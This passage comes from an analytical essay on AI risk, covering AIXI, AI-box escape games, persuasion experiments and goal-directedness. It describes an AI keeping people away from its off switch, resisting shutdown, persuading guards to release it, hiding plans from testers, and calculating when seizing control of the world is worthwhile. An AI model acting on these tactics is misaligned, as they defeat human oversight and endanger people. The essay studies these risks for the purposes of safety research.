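where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the source. If K is 1,000, the total is about 347. The stream never ends but the total error is finite, so the predictions must eventually become almost perfect. A machine that predicts human replies well enough can imitate a speaker, and AIXI has such a predictor built in. Hutter adds that an operator can supply extra knowledge in the first few cycles, in any format. The operator could start by showing AIXI a library of recorded conversations.

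Acting is harder than predicting. Hutter describes an environment in which one complicated output earns a reward and every other output earns nothing. Any agent can only try the candidates in some order, and with N of them it may fail N − 1 times. If the environment takes 40 bits to describe, that can mean about a trillion failures. But if AIXI's earlier observations leave only 3 of those bits unknown, about eight attempts are enough. Reading a great deal before it spoke would therefore help AIXI very much.

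In another of Hutter's examples, the agent's first action leads to either permanent reward or permanent failure. The agent can't tell beforehand which action will bring which outcome, so no amount of cleverness helps. A speaker is in this position if its only reader will leave for good after a bad first message.

AIXI's behavior also depends on the choice of reference machine, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. If the gibberish program took 10 bits on some other machine and the request program took 12, AIXI would start with gibberish. Hutter wrote in 2003 that AIXI depends only slightly on this choice. That is reasonable for prediction, because new data keep arriving and eventually outweigh any initial bias. But an agent sees only the results of the actions it tries, so it may never see the data that would correct its bias.

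Suppose the reference machine has a very short program in which silence earns a small reward and sending any message reduces the reward to zero forever. AIXI stays silent, so it never observes what a message would do and never eliminates the program. Some versions of AIXI would therefore never learn to talk, even if talking would earn far more reward. Engineers could make the agent take random actions occasionally, but it would then be less single-minded, because it would no longer choose every action by expected reward.

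### Whether AIXI can think about itself

TheAncientGeek had better grounds for his claim that AIXI cannot conceive of its own existence. The Cartesian barrier comes from Hutter's set-up, which puts the agent and the environment in two machines, each with a work tape that the other cannot read. AIXI's programs are hypotheses about the environment machine alone, and they take AIXI's actions as outside input. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating him.

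A further obstacle is that AIXI considers only computable programs but is not itself computable, so none of its hypotheses can contain an exact copy of AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that if the environment contains another AIXI, the true description of that environment is therefore not among the hypotheses either.

Critics call the practical difficulty the anvil problem. If AIXI controlled a robot, it could drop an anvil on its own computer. A fairly short program that models its world might consist of the laws of physics plus two patches. One patch inserts AIXI's actions at the wires leading out of the computer, and the other reads its observations from the wires leading in. In this program, the anvil crushes the processor but leaves the patches working, so AIXI predicts that it will go on acting afterwards. It will therefore drop the anvil if that earns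 a little extra reward.

But AIXI can also represent a world in which the anvil is fatal. Another program might have an extra clause that sets every reward to zero once the anvil lands. That program is computable, fits the same history and needs no concept of a self. It is longer, though, and if the clause takes ten bits, it starts with about a thousandth of the weight of the program without the clause. Milder experiences could make up for this, for example if small knocks to the computer had already reduced AIXI's reward. Engineers could arrange this on purpose, as a substitute for pain. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly, even though they have a concept of themselves.

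Armstrong, whose post about siren worlds started the original thread, discussed the question in *Would AIXI protect itself?* and later in *Can AIXI be trained to do anything a human can?*. He agreed that AIXI cannot identify the computer running its code as "me", but argued that it can sometimes treat harm to itself as harm to the world. Suppose pressing a switch turns AIXI off for an hour. To AIXI, the universe seems to jump forward an hour whenever someone presses it. AIXI loses an hour of possible rewards each time, so it learns to keep people away from the switch.

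In a stranger example, Armstrong imagines a button that alters AIXI's memory of what happened ten steps before the press. AIXI cannot link the button to the change directly, because the effect seems to come before its cause. But if it models people well, it can learn that when they are in a certain mood, the world changes and they press the button ten steps later. If the change lowers its reward, AIXI will try to keep people out of that mood. Armstrong concluded that, with practice, AIXI would probably protect its power supply and guard against harmful changes to its memory, but not against changes to its algorithm or the complete erasure of its memory.

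A commenter objected that AIXI cannot find itself in the universe, because it can only view the universe as computable. Another answered that AIXI could still have a simplified and useful model of itself, and that people's models of themselves are no better. I think the second commenter was right about ordinary hazards such as off switches, where a rough model is enough.

Nate Soares, a researcher at MIRI, argued in *Failures of an Embodied AIXI* that the trouble goes beyond self-protection. He imagined AIXItl, a cut-down version of AIXI that a computer could in principle run, inside a robot in a simulated world. In one game, another agent will trade only with a partner that has rewritten its own program so that it must keep the bargain. If AIXItl's outputs control the robot's motors, it cannot rewrite its program and loses the trade. If its outputs overwrite its program instead, it can make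 the change, but the machine is then no longer AIXItl, so Hutter's proofs about AIXItl may not apply to it.

One commenter proposed a way round this. AIXItl would run on a virtual machine, and each of its outputs would be a complete program for the robot, in a language whose programs always stop. The robot would run that program, with no access to a stored backup of AIXItl, and then reload the backup. This would let the robot bind itself for as long as one program runs. A partner who wanted a permanent commitment would still have reason to refuse, because the robot would always reload the old AIXItl afterwards.

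Another defender argued that AIXI could learn physics, look in a mirror and figure out how its own hardware works. Soares replied that AIXItl might notice that the contents of its memory chips match its calculations. But it would not pay a penny to stop a cosmic ray from corrupting its code, because in all its hypotheses its future actions come from the equation, whatever happens to the chips. He added that this does not make such agents stupid.

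The blind spot would not stop a boxed AIXI from persuading people to let it out. It needs only a program that predicts that certain messages will lead people to connect a cable, and that rewards will then rise. It could also learn to say "I" correctly, because listeners respond better to speakers who do. It would be weaker at keeping itself running, since it might wreck the hardware it depends on.

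### Maximisers that can model themselves

Researchers have since designed variants of AIXI without this blind spot, or with less of it. One approach uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers whether a given program's probability of outputting 1 is greater than p, even when the program itself consults the oracle. It avoids paradox by answering at random when the probability is exactly p. For example, a program could ask whether it is more likely than not to output 1, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and neither answer is wrong.

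Researchers at MIRI used such oracles in 2015 to build a reflective version of AIXI, whose hypotheses include programs that can consult the oracle. The agent is no harder to compute than its hypotheses, so they can include a world that contains the agent. Wyeth and Hutter call this an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. They note that some reflective oracle is computable in the limit, so a program can keep improving its approximation to the agent for as long as it runs. Their main reservation is that the model still assumes unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself.

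Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed another relative, Self-AIXI, in 2023. As *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) explains, Self-AIXI predicts its own behaviour instead of searching through every future sequence of actions. It keeps a collection of policies, which are rules for choosing actions, and gives more weight to those that have predicted its actions well. It then estimates how much reward would follow each available action if it carried on behaving as predicted, and takes the action with the highest estimate. People arguably plan in a similar way, since they make plans without being sure they will follow them.

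The original proposal assumed that the agent's own policy was somewhere in the collection, but did not construct such a collection. Wyeth and Hutter, with Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor, used reflective oracles to build one in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). Self-AIXI still starts by assuming that its policy and environment are independent, so it is not fully part of its world.

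The most direct repair is to drop the boundary and treat actions and observations as one long sequence, which a single program might explain. Wyeth and Hutter analyse this agent, which they call joint AIXI. They show that for some sequences of actions, it never reliably learns a very simple environment in which each observation just copies the action before it. A standard adjustment to its probabilities fixes the problem for every environment without randomness. An adversary picks the sequences that cause the failure, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose such actions itself.

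Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went further and described an agent that is only a set of bits inside the universe's computation. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this seems to capture every problem that comes from an agent being part of the world, but they doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

An agent may not need an explicit model of the world. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) presents AIQI, which predicts how much reward will follow an action rather than what the environment will do. In the button example, AIQI would learn how much reward to expect after a request and after gibberish without representing the reader.

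AIXI's inability to model itself therefore comes from how Hutter separated the agent from its environment, and reward maximisation doesn't require it. Half of TheAncientGeek's fifth premise is a fair description of the original equation, but it doesn't apply to every machine that relentlessly pursues a goal.

### Why nobody can run AIXI

These mathematical results don't show that anyone can build a talking maximiser. A program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's action, but nobody can ever be sure that it has settled, and Hutter says the convergence is extremely slow.

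He designed AIXItl to get round this. It considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. AIXItl first searches all proofs up to a fixed length and keeps only the programs proven never to overestimate their reward. In each cycle it runs these programs and takes the action with the highest estimate.

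AIXItl's computing time per cycle grows as t × 2^l, where l is the maximum program length in bits and t is the time limit for each program. A 1,000-bit program is only as long as 125 characters of plain text, yet 2^1000 has 302 digits. AIXItl could therefore never reach a program large enough to hold a conversation. The demand for proofs is another difficulty, because Hutter concedes that some programs may act well but need an unreasonably long time to justify their actions. Conversation is probably full of such cases, since making a good joke is much easier than proving how much reward it will bring.

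In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues took a more practical route. Their program replaces the set of all possible programs with a prediction method from data compression, and it samples possible futures instead of examining them all. Sampling is essential even in tiny worlds, because two actions and two possible responses per cycle produce more than a trillion paths through the next 20 cycles.

The program learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a very simple form of poker by trial and error, without anyone giving it the rules. Hutter called the results impressive and hoped that a variant might learn hundreds of arcade games, though none of those games requires English.

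These limits are evidence against building a fluent maximiser by scaling AIXI down, but they are little evidence against other methods. Hutter suggested in 2003 that a practical version of AIXI might use neural networks to process its inputs and outputs. A maximiser with such networks would not have to learn language from scratch.

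## Whether a dangerous system needs fluent language

If a single-minded machine could do serious harm without talking to anyone, it would matter much less whether it could also be fluent. TheAncientGeek's argument avoids this possibility by starting with a boxed AI, which can act only through the people who read its output. This was a natural way to picture the problem in 2014. Yudkowsky had devised a game in 2002 in which one player tries to talk his way out of confinement.

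### The AI-box experiments

The game grew out of an argument over a proposal to keep an AI in sealed hardware, with a single channel to its programmers, until they were convinced it was safe. Yudkowsky replied that an AI far more intelligent than people would persuade them to let it out. When people insisted that they could always say no, he offered to test them in a private chat of at least two hours. He would play the AI, the other person would play the gatekeeper, and he would pay if the gatekeeper didn't let him out. Nathan Russell played for 10 dollars in March 2002 and David McFadzean for 20 dollars that July, and both let him out.

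Yudkowsky wrote a full set of rules after the second game. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats, and the gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly and voluntarily, so a trick doesn't count. The gatekeeper must keep talking until time is up but may resist in any way, including by being illogical or simply refusing. The AI player decides how any test within the story turns out. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, for example, the AI player can say "here it is", and both players then treat the cure as real. Neither player may reveal anything except the result unless both agree.

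He later played three more games, after checking that his opponents could afford to lose the money. In a passage quoted by the online encyclopedia Knowledge (XXG), he says that he won the first and lost the next two. In other people's games, too, the AI player has sometimes won and sometimes lost. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a win for the AI player. In *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player lost to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting.

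Yudkowsky fairly calls his results "strictly anecdotal evidence". He got out in three of five games. Even if his opponents had been a random sample of possible guards, that score would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. But they were volunteers with an interest in the dispute, so the score is even harder to apply to other people.

The secrecy is a bigger problem, because without transcripts nobody can tell whether Yudkowsky won with an argument that would move a real guard. A gatekeeper might have opened the box to make other people take AI risk seriously, for example. Someone guarding a real AI would have no such reason, and would be risking far more than a small sum of money. Yudkowsky keeps the transcripts secret because anyone who read one could say that the argument wouldn't have worked on them. He has a point, since people are poor judges of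 what would persuade them.

The games are evidence against the claim that a determined person can always say no. If a gatekeeper sincerely believed this and then released the AI, he was wrong about himself, and he lost to a human opponent. This is some evidence that an AI could talk its way out, but it can't be used to estimate how often a machine would succeed.

The rules also differ from real confinement, in some ways favouring the AI player and in others the gatekeeper. A commenter on the losing AI player's account said he would tell a real AI that its argument sounded plausible, then think about it overnight and consult other clever people. The rules forbid the gatekeeper to consult anyone, and the AI player can declare that a week has passed. But a real AI could use tricks and look for a weaker target than the official guard, such as Yudkowsky's example of a night janitor with a mobile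 phone.

The AI's chance of persuading a guard to let it out also rises with the number of conversations. If a guard has a 1 per cent chance of giving in during any one conversation, the chance that the AI gets out over 100 conversations is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If two guards must both agree, and they decide independently, each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and the chance over 100 attempts falls to about 1 per cent. But the guards may not be independent, since an argument that convinces one may well convince a colleague with the same training.

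### What gets out of a box without persuasion

Armstrong examined confinement more systematically with two Oxford colleagues, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). They considered an "Oracle AI", which only answers questions. They thought its makers should always use physical barriers, but that barriers alone would not make it safe. Bostrom later suggested building several slightly different oracles and comparing their answers, so that a lie from one would stand out, though this helps only if they don't all tell the same lie.

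An oracle is useful only if people act on its answers, so it can be dangerous without being eloquent. Yudkowsky indirectly acknowledges this danger in his rules. The AI player does not win if the gatekeeper accepts a complicated blueprint for a manufacturing device, or grants "input-only" internet access that can still send requests to any website, even though a real AI could use either to escape. Yudkowsky excluded these cases to test persuasion alone, but anyone designing a real box would have to account for them. A machine that outputs only computer code could do harm as soon as someone ran the code, even if the machine had never exchanged a sentence with its keepers.

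The keepers may also let the AI out because they want to. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that people could lose control of AI by deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems. A company might do this because an AI that can send emails and run programs earns more than one that can only answer questions. The AI would not have to argue for its freedom. So the first premise is too strong even for an AI that starts in a box. It holds only if the keepers never run, build or connect anything the machine gives them and have no reason of their own to let it out.

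### Bostrom's six abilities

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes six abilities that would particularly help an AI take control of the world. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8* summarises them. Intelligence amplification lets the AI improve its own mind. Strategising helps it reach distant goals and overcome opposition. Social manipulation helps it escape human control and win support. Hacking also helps it escape, and gives it computers, money and infrastructure. Technology research could produce weapons and surveillance, and economic productivity earns money to pay for everything else.

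Bostrom calls these "superpowers" and says an AI has one only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation in that area. Beating the best human debater would fall far short of a social-manipulation superpower.

Of the six abilities, only social manipulation is essentially skill with language. Some fluency would make the other five easier, since hackers often get a password by asking for it, a business needs customers, and a weapon designer needs someone to build the weapon. But a hacker can also exploit a flaw in software that no one is monitoring, and a trading program can make money without writing a sentence.

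One ability can also make up for the lack of another. According to the guide, Bostrom thinks an AI that was very good at AI research might build its own social skills. A machine could therefore start without eloquence and acquire it when it became useful, as TheAncientGeek's opponents also claimed in 2014. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, one reader argued that social skills could likewise make up for a lack of research ability, because a superb manipulator could get human researchers to improve it. The reader added that an AI with merely human social skills could do the same if it had plenty of money, which it might get by hacking.

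Another participant imagined an AI that could only place buy and sell orders. If it traded well enough to acquire a large share of the world's assets, he argued, it could cause a catastrophe without any other ability. Someone objected that governments would close the stock markets before they let one trader become so dominant, and would make people buy shares in person, on paper. This is a good objection, and it applies beyond trading. An AI with one narrow strength is easier to stop because its opponents need to block only one route. Eloquence would help the trader lobby against the closure, so it might need language to keep people from stopping it, even though it could do the damage without it.

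The guide also reports a more general criticism from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who denied that a large gain in intelligence must bring a comparable gain in power. Bostrom compares people facing a superintelligence to mice facing people, and Davis asked whether mice facing an elephant might be a better comparison. If he is right, all six routes, including persuasion, are harder than Bostrom supposed.

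### Systems that nobody has boxed

Developers now give many AI systems internet access and software tools, and institutions are connecting them to sensitive networks. In January 2026 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that Grok, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, would join Google's AI inside the Pentagon's network, and promised to make military data available to such systems. A system that already has this kind of access doesn't need to persuade anyone to grant it before it can act.

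*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* names Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities, as the kind of system that needs continuous monitoring because it might power fully autonomous cyber agents. Such an agent would mainly have to defeat software. The document also lists warning signs that researchers have begun to track, including a system copying itself without help, resisting shutdown, and improving the software around the model that lets it act. None of these requires the system to persuade anyone. According to the document, current systems are not yet capable enough to escape human control.

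The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the scientific evidence on advanced AI, also emphasises abilities other than persuasion. Its account of how people might lose control includes systems that can evade oversight and carry out long-term plans, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The report itself says that abilities that could undermine control have improved in tests, but that there is too little evidence to determine whether they will lead to a real loss of control.

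Some of that evidence concerns deception, which often doesn't depend on language. The report describes models that can tell when someone is testing them, and models that find illegitimate ways to score well and learn to hide their plans for doing so. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test misleads its developers without having to persuade them in words. A system that controlled a power station and never wrote anything could do the same.

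### How persuasive language models are

Eloquence would still help a dangerous AI because people control things it might need to pursue its goal. They approve purchases, grant access to networks, decide which warnings to investigate, and can switch machines off. An AI that could reliably persuade them would have less need to break into computer systems.

Experiments now provide good evidence of how far language models can persuade people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* later that year, describes how 19 models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive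 conversation. One of the most persuasive models, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, raised agreement by almost 12 points. In a follow-up a month after the first experiment, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective of eight strategies. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was just told to be as persuasive as possible. The methods people tend to fear had less effect. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average, and telling the model to appeal to the listener's moral values did worse than the simple instruction. These results differ greatly from the AI-box games, which suggest that an AI would manipulate people by working out what each one is thinking.

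The researchers also trained a second model to predict how much each reply would change the listener's mind. At every turn, the system produced at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the best prediction. This raised the persuasive effect of a small model, which can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. AIXI would also choose its words by their predicted effect, but it would compare every possible message. Even this crude version of the procedure made a fluent system more persuasive.

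A year later, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested models against skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. In the first three, the human persuaders included ordinary online workers, 56 elite debaters, 19 professional canvassers and the winners of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters, four of whom were world champions, chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

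The models beat every group: ordinary workers by 8.2 points, the tournament winners by 5.6, the debaters by 4.6 and the canvassers by 5.9. Among listeners who had opposed the position at the start, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group.

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters used more facts afterwards, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The models normally replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Holding the models to human speed and length closed the gap, and they did exactly as well as the coached debaters.

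This suggests that limiting a boxed AI to short, slow messages would be a simple precaution. It would remove the advantage that these experiments measured, but the AI would still be as persuasive as a world-class debater, so the guard would not be fully protected. The limit would also make the AI less useful.

In the last experiment, listeners could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, by 21.3 pence. So the models can change what people do as well as what they say they believe, at least when it costs people less than a pound.

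### From a survey to a guard

The listeners in these experiments were paid volunteers answering questions about policy or charity, and they had no duty to refuse. They didn't know whether their partner was a person or a machine, and nobody had warned them that it might be trying to manipulate them. A guard would know that the speaker was a machine, that it might try to escape, and that he could lose his job or much more if he released it. Knowing that it is a machine may not protect him much, since earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that labelling a message as AI-written did not make it less persuasive. The warning and the duty to refuse are more important differences, but these experiments didn't test the effect of either.

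Changing someone's opinion also may not change their decision. If a guard's willingness to open the box starts at 2 on a scale of 100, adding 14 points takes it to 16, and the guard presumably keeps the box shut. The same shift could sway a manager who is undecided about giving an AI system more access. Existing evidence therefore gives more reason to worry about routine approvals than about escapes.

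The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted listeners from the first three experiments again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations. An AI that needed lasting political support would therefore have to keep persuading people, though it would need to convince someone only once to get a cable connected.

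*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues against imagining an AI as a salesman making a pitch. The essay describes a busy politician whose AI adviser has usually been right. He once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and his state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Later the AI tells him, falsely, that a longtime human adviser is undermining him. A think-tank report, constituents' emails and a remark from his chief of staff seem to confirm this, but they all trace back in some way to the same AI. He has no particular reason to doubt this claim more than the AI's many surprising claims that proved true.

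In this story the AI needs fluency, a record of good advice and control over much of what the politician reads, but little rhetorical skill. It still counts as eloquent because it changes what he believes, though it does so by being useful. The scenario is more worrying than the AI-box games in one respect, because a gatekeeper can decide in advance to ignore everything the AI says, while a politician who ignores a good adviser will lose ground to rivals who listen to theirs.

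One objection is that someone would expose the lie. The essay replies that people often keep false beliefs despite correction, especially when a trusted source supports them. Hackenburg and colleagues' results offer some support for this. Listeners' belief that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the number of inaccurate claims it made, with a correlation of only 0.05. But those listeners had a few minutes and no reason to check, while the politician has a month, a staff and an adviser who will defend himself. The story also assumes that one AI influences nearly all the politician's sources and that no rival AI contradicts it. The essay accepts that competing systems might expose one another, and recommends putting them in a position to do so.

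Developers have disagreed about how seriously to take persuasion. In April 2025, OpenAI removed it from its Preparedness Framework, which lists the capabilities the company tracks because they could cause severe harm. The experiments behind *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* were still running at the time. That September, two months after the results appeared, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its similar Frontier Safety Framework. The first trial against expert persuaders began in October. A company concerned mainly with machines that break out of their computers could reasonably put hacking first. But the later results strengthen the case for tracking persuasion as well, since a company that relies on human approval to restrain its systems needs to know how easily those systems can persuade people to give it.

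### One route among several

An AI needs eloquence to be dangerous only if it is under unusually strict confinement, where its guards read what it writes but never put it to use and do not want to release it. Otherwise, it could do serious harm by hacking, by producing something dangerous that people build or run, or by controlling equipment already connected to it. Eloquence is also not sufficient, because a persuasive AI must still reach someone with the power to do what it wants. So far, no published experiment shows a language model persuading a forewarned guard to abandon his duty.

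This weakens the first step of TheAncientGeek's argument. People who fear an unconfined AI don't have to show that it could be eloquent, but they still have to show that it could combine relentless pursuit of a goal with some other dangerous skill. His demand for proof of compatibility then applies to that skill instead. In practice, a dangerous system may be eloquent anyway. Claude Mythos, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* singles out for its hacking, is a fluent language model.

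## Whether a dangerous system needs a single overriding goal

TheAncientGeek's argument also assumes that a dangerous AI must pursue some arbitrary goal relentlessly, because otherwise it would have no strong reason to leave its box. AIXI is the extreme case. Many machines fall far short of AIXI and still pursue goals in some sense, so it matters how relentlessly an AI must pursue a goal to be dangerous.

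### Three grades of goal pursuit

A machine shows task persistence if it keeps working at a job someone has given it and tries another method when one fails. A program told to book a flight might try a second airline when the first airline's website crashes, but it stops once it has the ticket.

A machine has stable preferences if it favours some outcomes over others across different tasks and over long periods, whoever is giving it instructions. Most people have them. A woman who wants her children to do well wants it at work, on holiday and next year. But she also wants other things, and at some point she decides that each of her goals is going well enough.

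An unlimited maximiser ranks every action by one quantity and always prefers more of it. A machine can be single-minded without being an unlimited maximiser. For example, a machine that cares only about winning its current chess game has nothing left to pursue once the game is over. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, uses a similar example to argue that only long-term goals make an AI dangerous. In that example, someone who cares most about winning a timed game shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to invest in better chess.

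Grace's essay lists gaps in the usual argument for existential risk from AI, and the first concerns the word "goal-directed". She defines a utility maximiser as a system that always does whatever scores highest on one fixed scale of outcomes, given its beliefs. No physical system can do all the calculation this requires, so real goal-pursuers, including people, are at best what she calls pseudo-agents, which push towards a goal without taking every opportunity to advance it. She describes a range from a thermostat, to a thermostat that also controls the windows, to a system that keeps the room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research, influencing the owner's culture and building a mining empire.

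"Weak pseudo-agents" are near the bottom of the range. Grace imagines a robot that runs on a huge number of if-then rules, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. Its designers could choose the rules so that it reliably tidies a house. But it would not look for strange new ways to make the house tidy, and nothing in it would push it to pursue tidiness more consistently.

The usual argument works only if "goal-directed" means the same thing throughout. Companies want systems that can take an objective and achieve it, which is a reason to expect task persistence. But the claim that nearly any goal would be deadly depends on systems being close to utility maximisers. Grace doubts that the reasons to expect task persistence are also reasons to expect something close to utility maximisation. TheAncientGeek similarly objected to using one word for two different machines.

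### Why maximising is dangerous

Suppose one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. Grace points out that they are probably rivals if both projects might fail for lack of energy, even though they seem able to agree on red cubes. An unlimited maximiser is in this position with everyone, because it always has some further use for whatever other people have.

The same reasoning is central to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025), in which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues argue that self-preservation and power-seeking are likely to emerge whatever goal an agent starts with. They describe two ways an agent could end up with a goal its makers did not intend. The makers may state the goal badly, as legislators do when they leave loopholes in a law. Or they may state it perfectly, but the agent may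 learn a different goal that produces the same behaviour during training.

They also cite an earlier result that the best way for an agent to maximise its reward, if it can seize control of that reward, is to do so and preserve itself. A participant in the 2014 thread treated pressing the reward button forever and killing the operators as alternatives, but a maximiser that could foresee being switched off would have a reason to do both.

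Limiting an AI's goal can greatly change when it should try to take control of the world. Suppose an AI has a 90 per cent chance of completing its job by ordinary means. It would certainly complete the job if it controlled the world, and would certainly fail if it tried to take control and lost. If it cares only about completing the job, it should try to take control only if its chance of winning is above 90 per cent. Now suppose it wants as many paperclips as possible, and expects a billion from ordinary work but 10²⁰ from controlling the world. Trying to take control is then worthwhile at any chance of winning above one in a hundred billion, although the AI would do better to wait if its odds were improving.

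Grace makes a related point about her own goals. She wants some good romance, and taking over the universe would in principle help, but it is so difficult that the idea is laughable. She grants that a takeover might be easier for an AI, but asks whether it would be easier by enough to turn a useless option into the obvious best one. That is a fair question if the AI's goal is limited, but if the goal is unlimited, the potential gain can outweigh very poor odds.

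Limiting an AI's goal does not make it safe if its effort has no limit. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) retells a version of Bostrom's paperclip story in which the AI must make exactly one million paperclips. It makes them, then keeps recounting in case it has made a mistake, and eventually turns the solar system into counting equipment. If each recount removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt, its confidence rises from 99 per cent to 99.9 and then 99.99, and another recount always raises it a little more. A machine that stopped at 99.9 per cent would not be a maximiser, and it would be much safer.

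A system can have some instrumental goals even if it is far from being a maximiser. A program told to finish a report by Friday cannot finish it if someone switches it off on Wednesday. If the program is persistent enough and can foresee the shutdown, it has a reason to prevent it. That reason disappears when the report is done, so it doesn't support a plan that would take years to work.

### Imitators and Scientist AI

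If strong goal pursuit is the source of the danger, developers could try to build capable systems without it. Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, and Michael Cohen argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025) that a familiar kind of program, trained to do what a person would do in the same situation, already qualifies. No one has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they did. A program that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person, whereas an advanced imitator should imitate people well.

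Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments for the opposite conclusion, most of which describe some part of the imitator developing its own aims. For example, Yudkowsky pointed out that a program able to simulate a person reasoning from ends to means must itself contain the ability to reason that way. Cohen and Hutter reply that this ability does nothing without a goal, a list of possible actions and an account of what those actions do. When the imitator works out how a person would manufacture computers, it produces a list of the emails that person would send, but somebody or something still has to send them.

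Another argument is that a hidden agent inside the network might imitate people faithfully during training so that it can act on its real goal later. Cohen and Hutter answer that the agent's only useful job during training would be to approve the work of the part that does the imitating. They say a rock could do that job, so training should replace the agent with something simpler. They admit that their answer is not conclusive, because it depends on how engineers design the network.

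They also consider an imitator that is continuing a story about a superintelligence taking over the world. The story's human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so an accurate imitation of the author won't contain a working plan. The argument is convincing for extinction, which no author knows how to bring about. It is much less reassuring for smaller harms, because an imitator playing a fraudster could send real emails.

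Mathematical work supports part of the case. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an imitator that can query its human demonstrator about what to do, and does so less often as it learns. If an event would have been unlikely with the human acting throughout, there is an upper limit on how likely it is with the imitator in charge.

A harder problem is that developers would run many copies of an imitator, faster than human speed. Cohen is also one of Bengio's co-authors, and their paper is more worried about imitation. It warns that an AI which only imitates human goals and ways of thinking could still surpass people, because many copies can run in parallel and exchange information quickly. That could be a serious danger if the AI also had an ordinary human instinct for self-preservation or ordinary moral flaws. No person has ever taken over the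 world, which is good evidence about individuals but much weaker evidence about a million copies of one person working together at fifty times normal speed.

Bengio and colleagues therefore propose a "Scientist AI" that explains human behaviour instead of imitating it. One part generates theories that might explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. A doctor could ask how likely a patient is to recover with a certain drug, then ask for the reasons behind the answer. The machine would answer without having a goal for the patient's outcome.

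Even a pure predictor can influence what it predicts. A published election forecast, for example, may change how people vote. A predictor scored on its accuracy might therefore score higher by choosing forecasts that make themselves come true. The proposal guards against this by fixing the training objective independently of real-world events. It also has the machine answer as if it did not exist or could not affect events. Its designers expect the machine to become safer with more computing power, which should bring it closer to the training problem's single best solution. In 2025 the proposal was still a research plan.

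An imitator and a Scientist AI could both be fluent without pursuing a goal of their own. Both proposals would prevent the danger by separating fluency from single-mindedness, two traits that TheAncientGeek doubted anyone could combine.

### How a predictor becomes an agent

Keeping predictors and agents apart may be difficult, because a good predictor needs very little added to become an agent. A short program could list the available actions, use the predictor to estimate how likely each one is to produce some desired result, carry out the action with the highest probability, and repeat. AIXI has this structure and uses Solomonoff's predictor for the estimates. Anyone with access to the predictor could easily write such a program.

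People would also have good commercial reasons to write it. Someone with a tool that only answers questions has to look at the objective, decide what to do and then ask for help. As Grace notes, a goal-directed system automates that strategic work. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out another commercial weakness of pure imitation, which is that there is no reason to expect a pure imitator to become more capable than the people it imitates. A company that wants better-than-human work has to add something to imitation.

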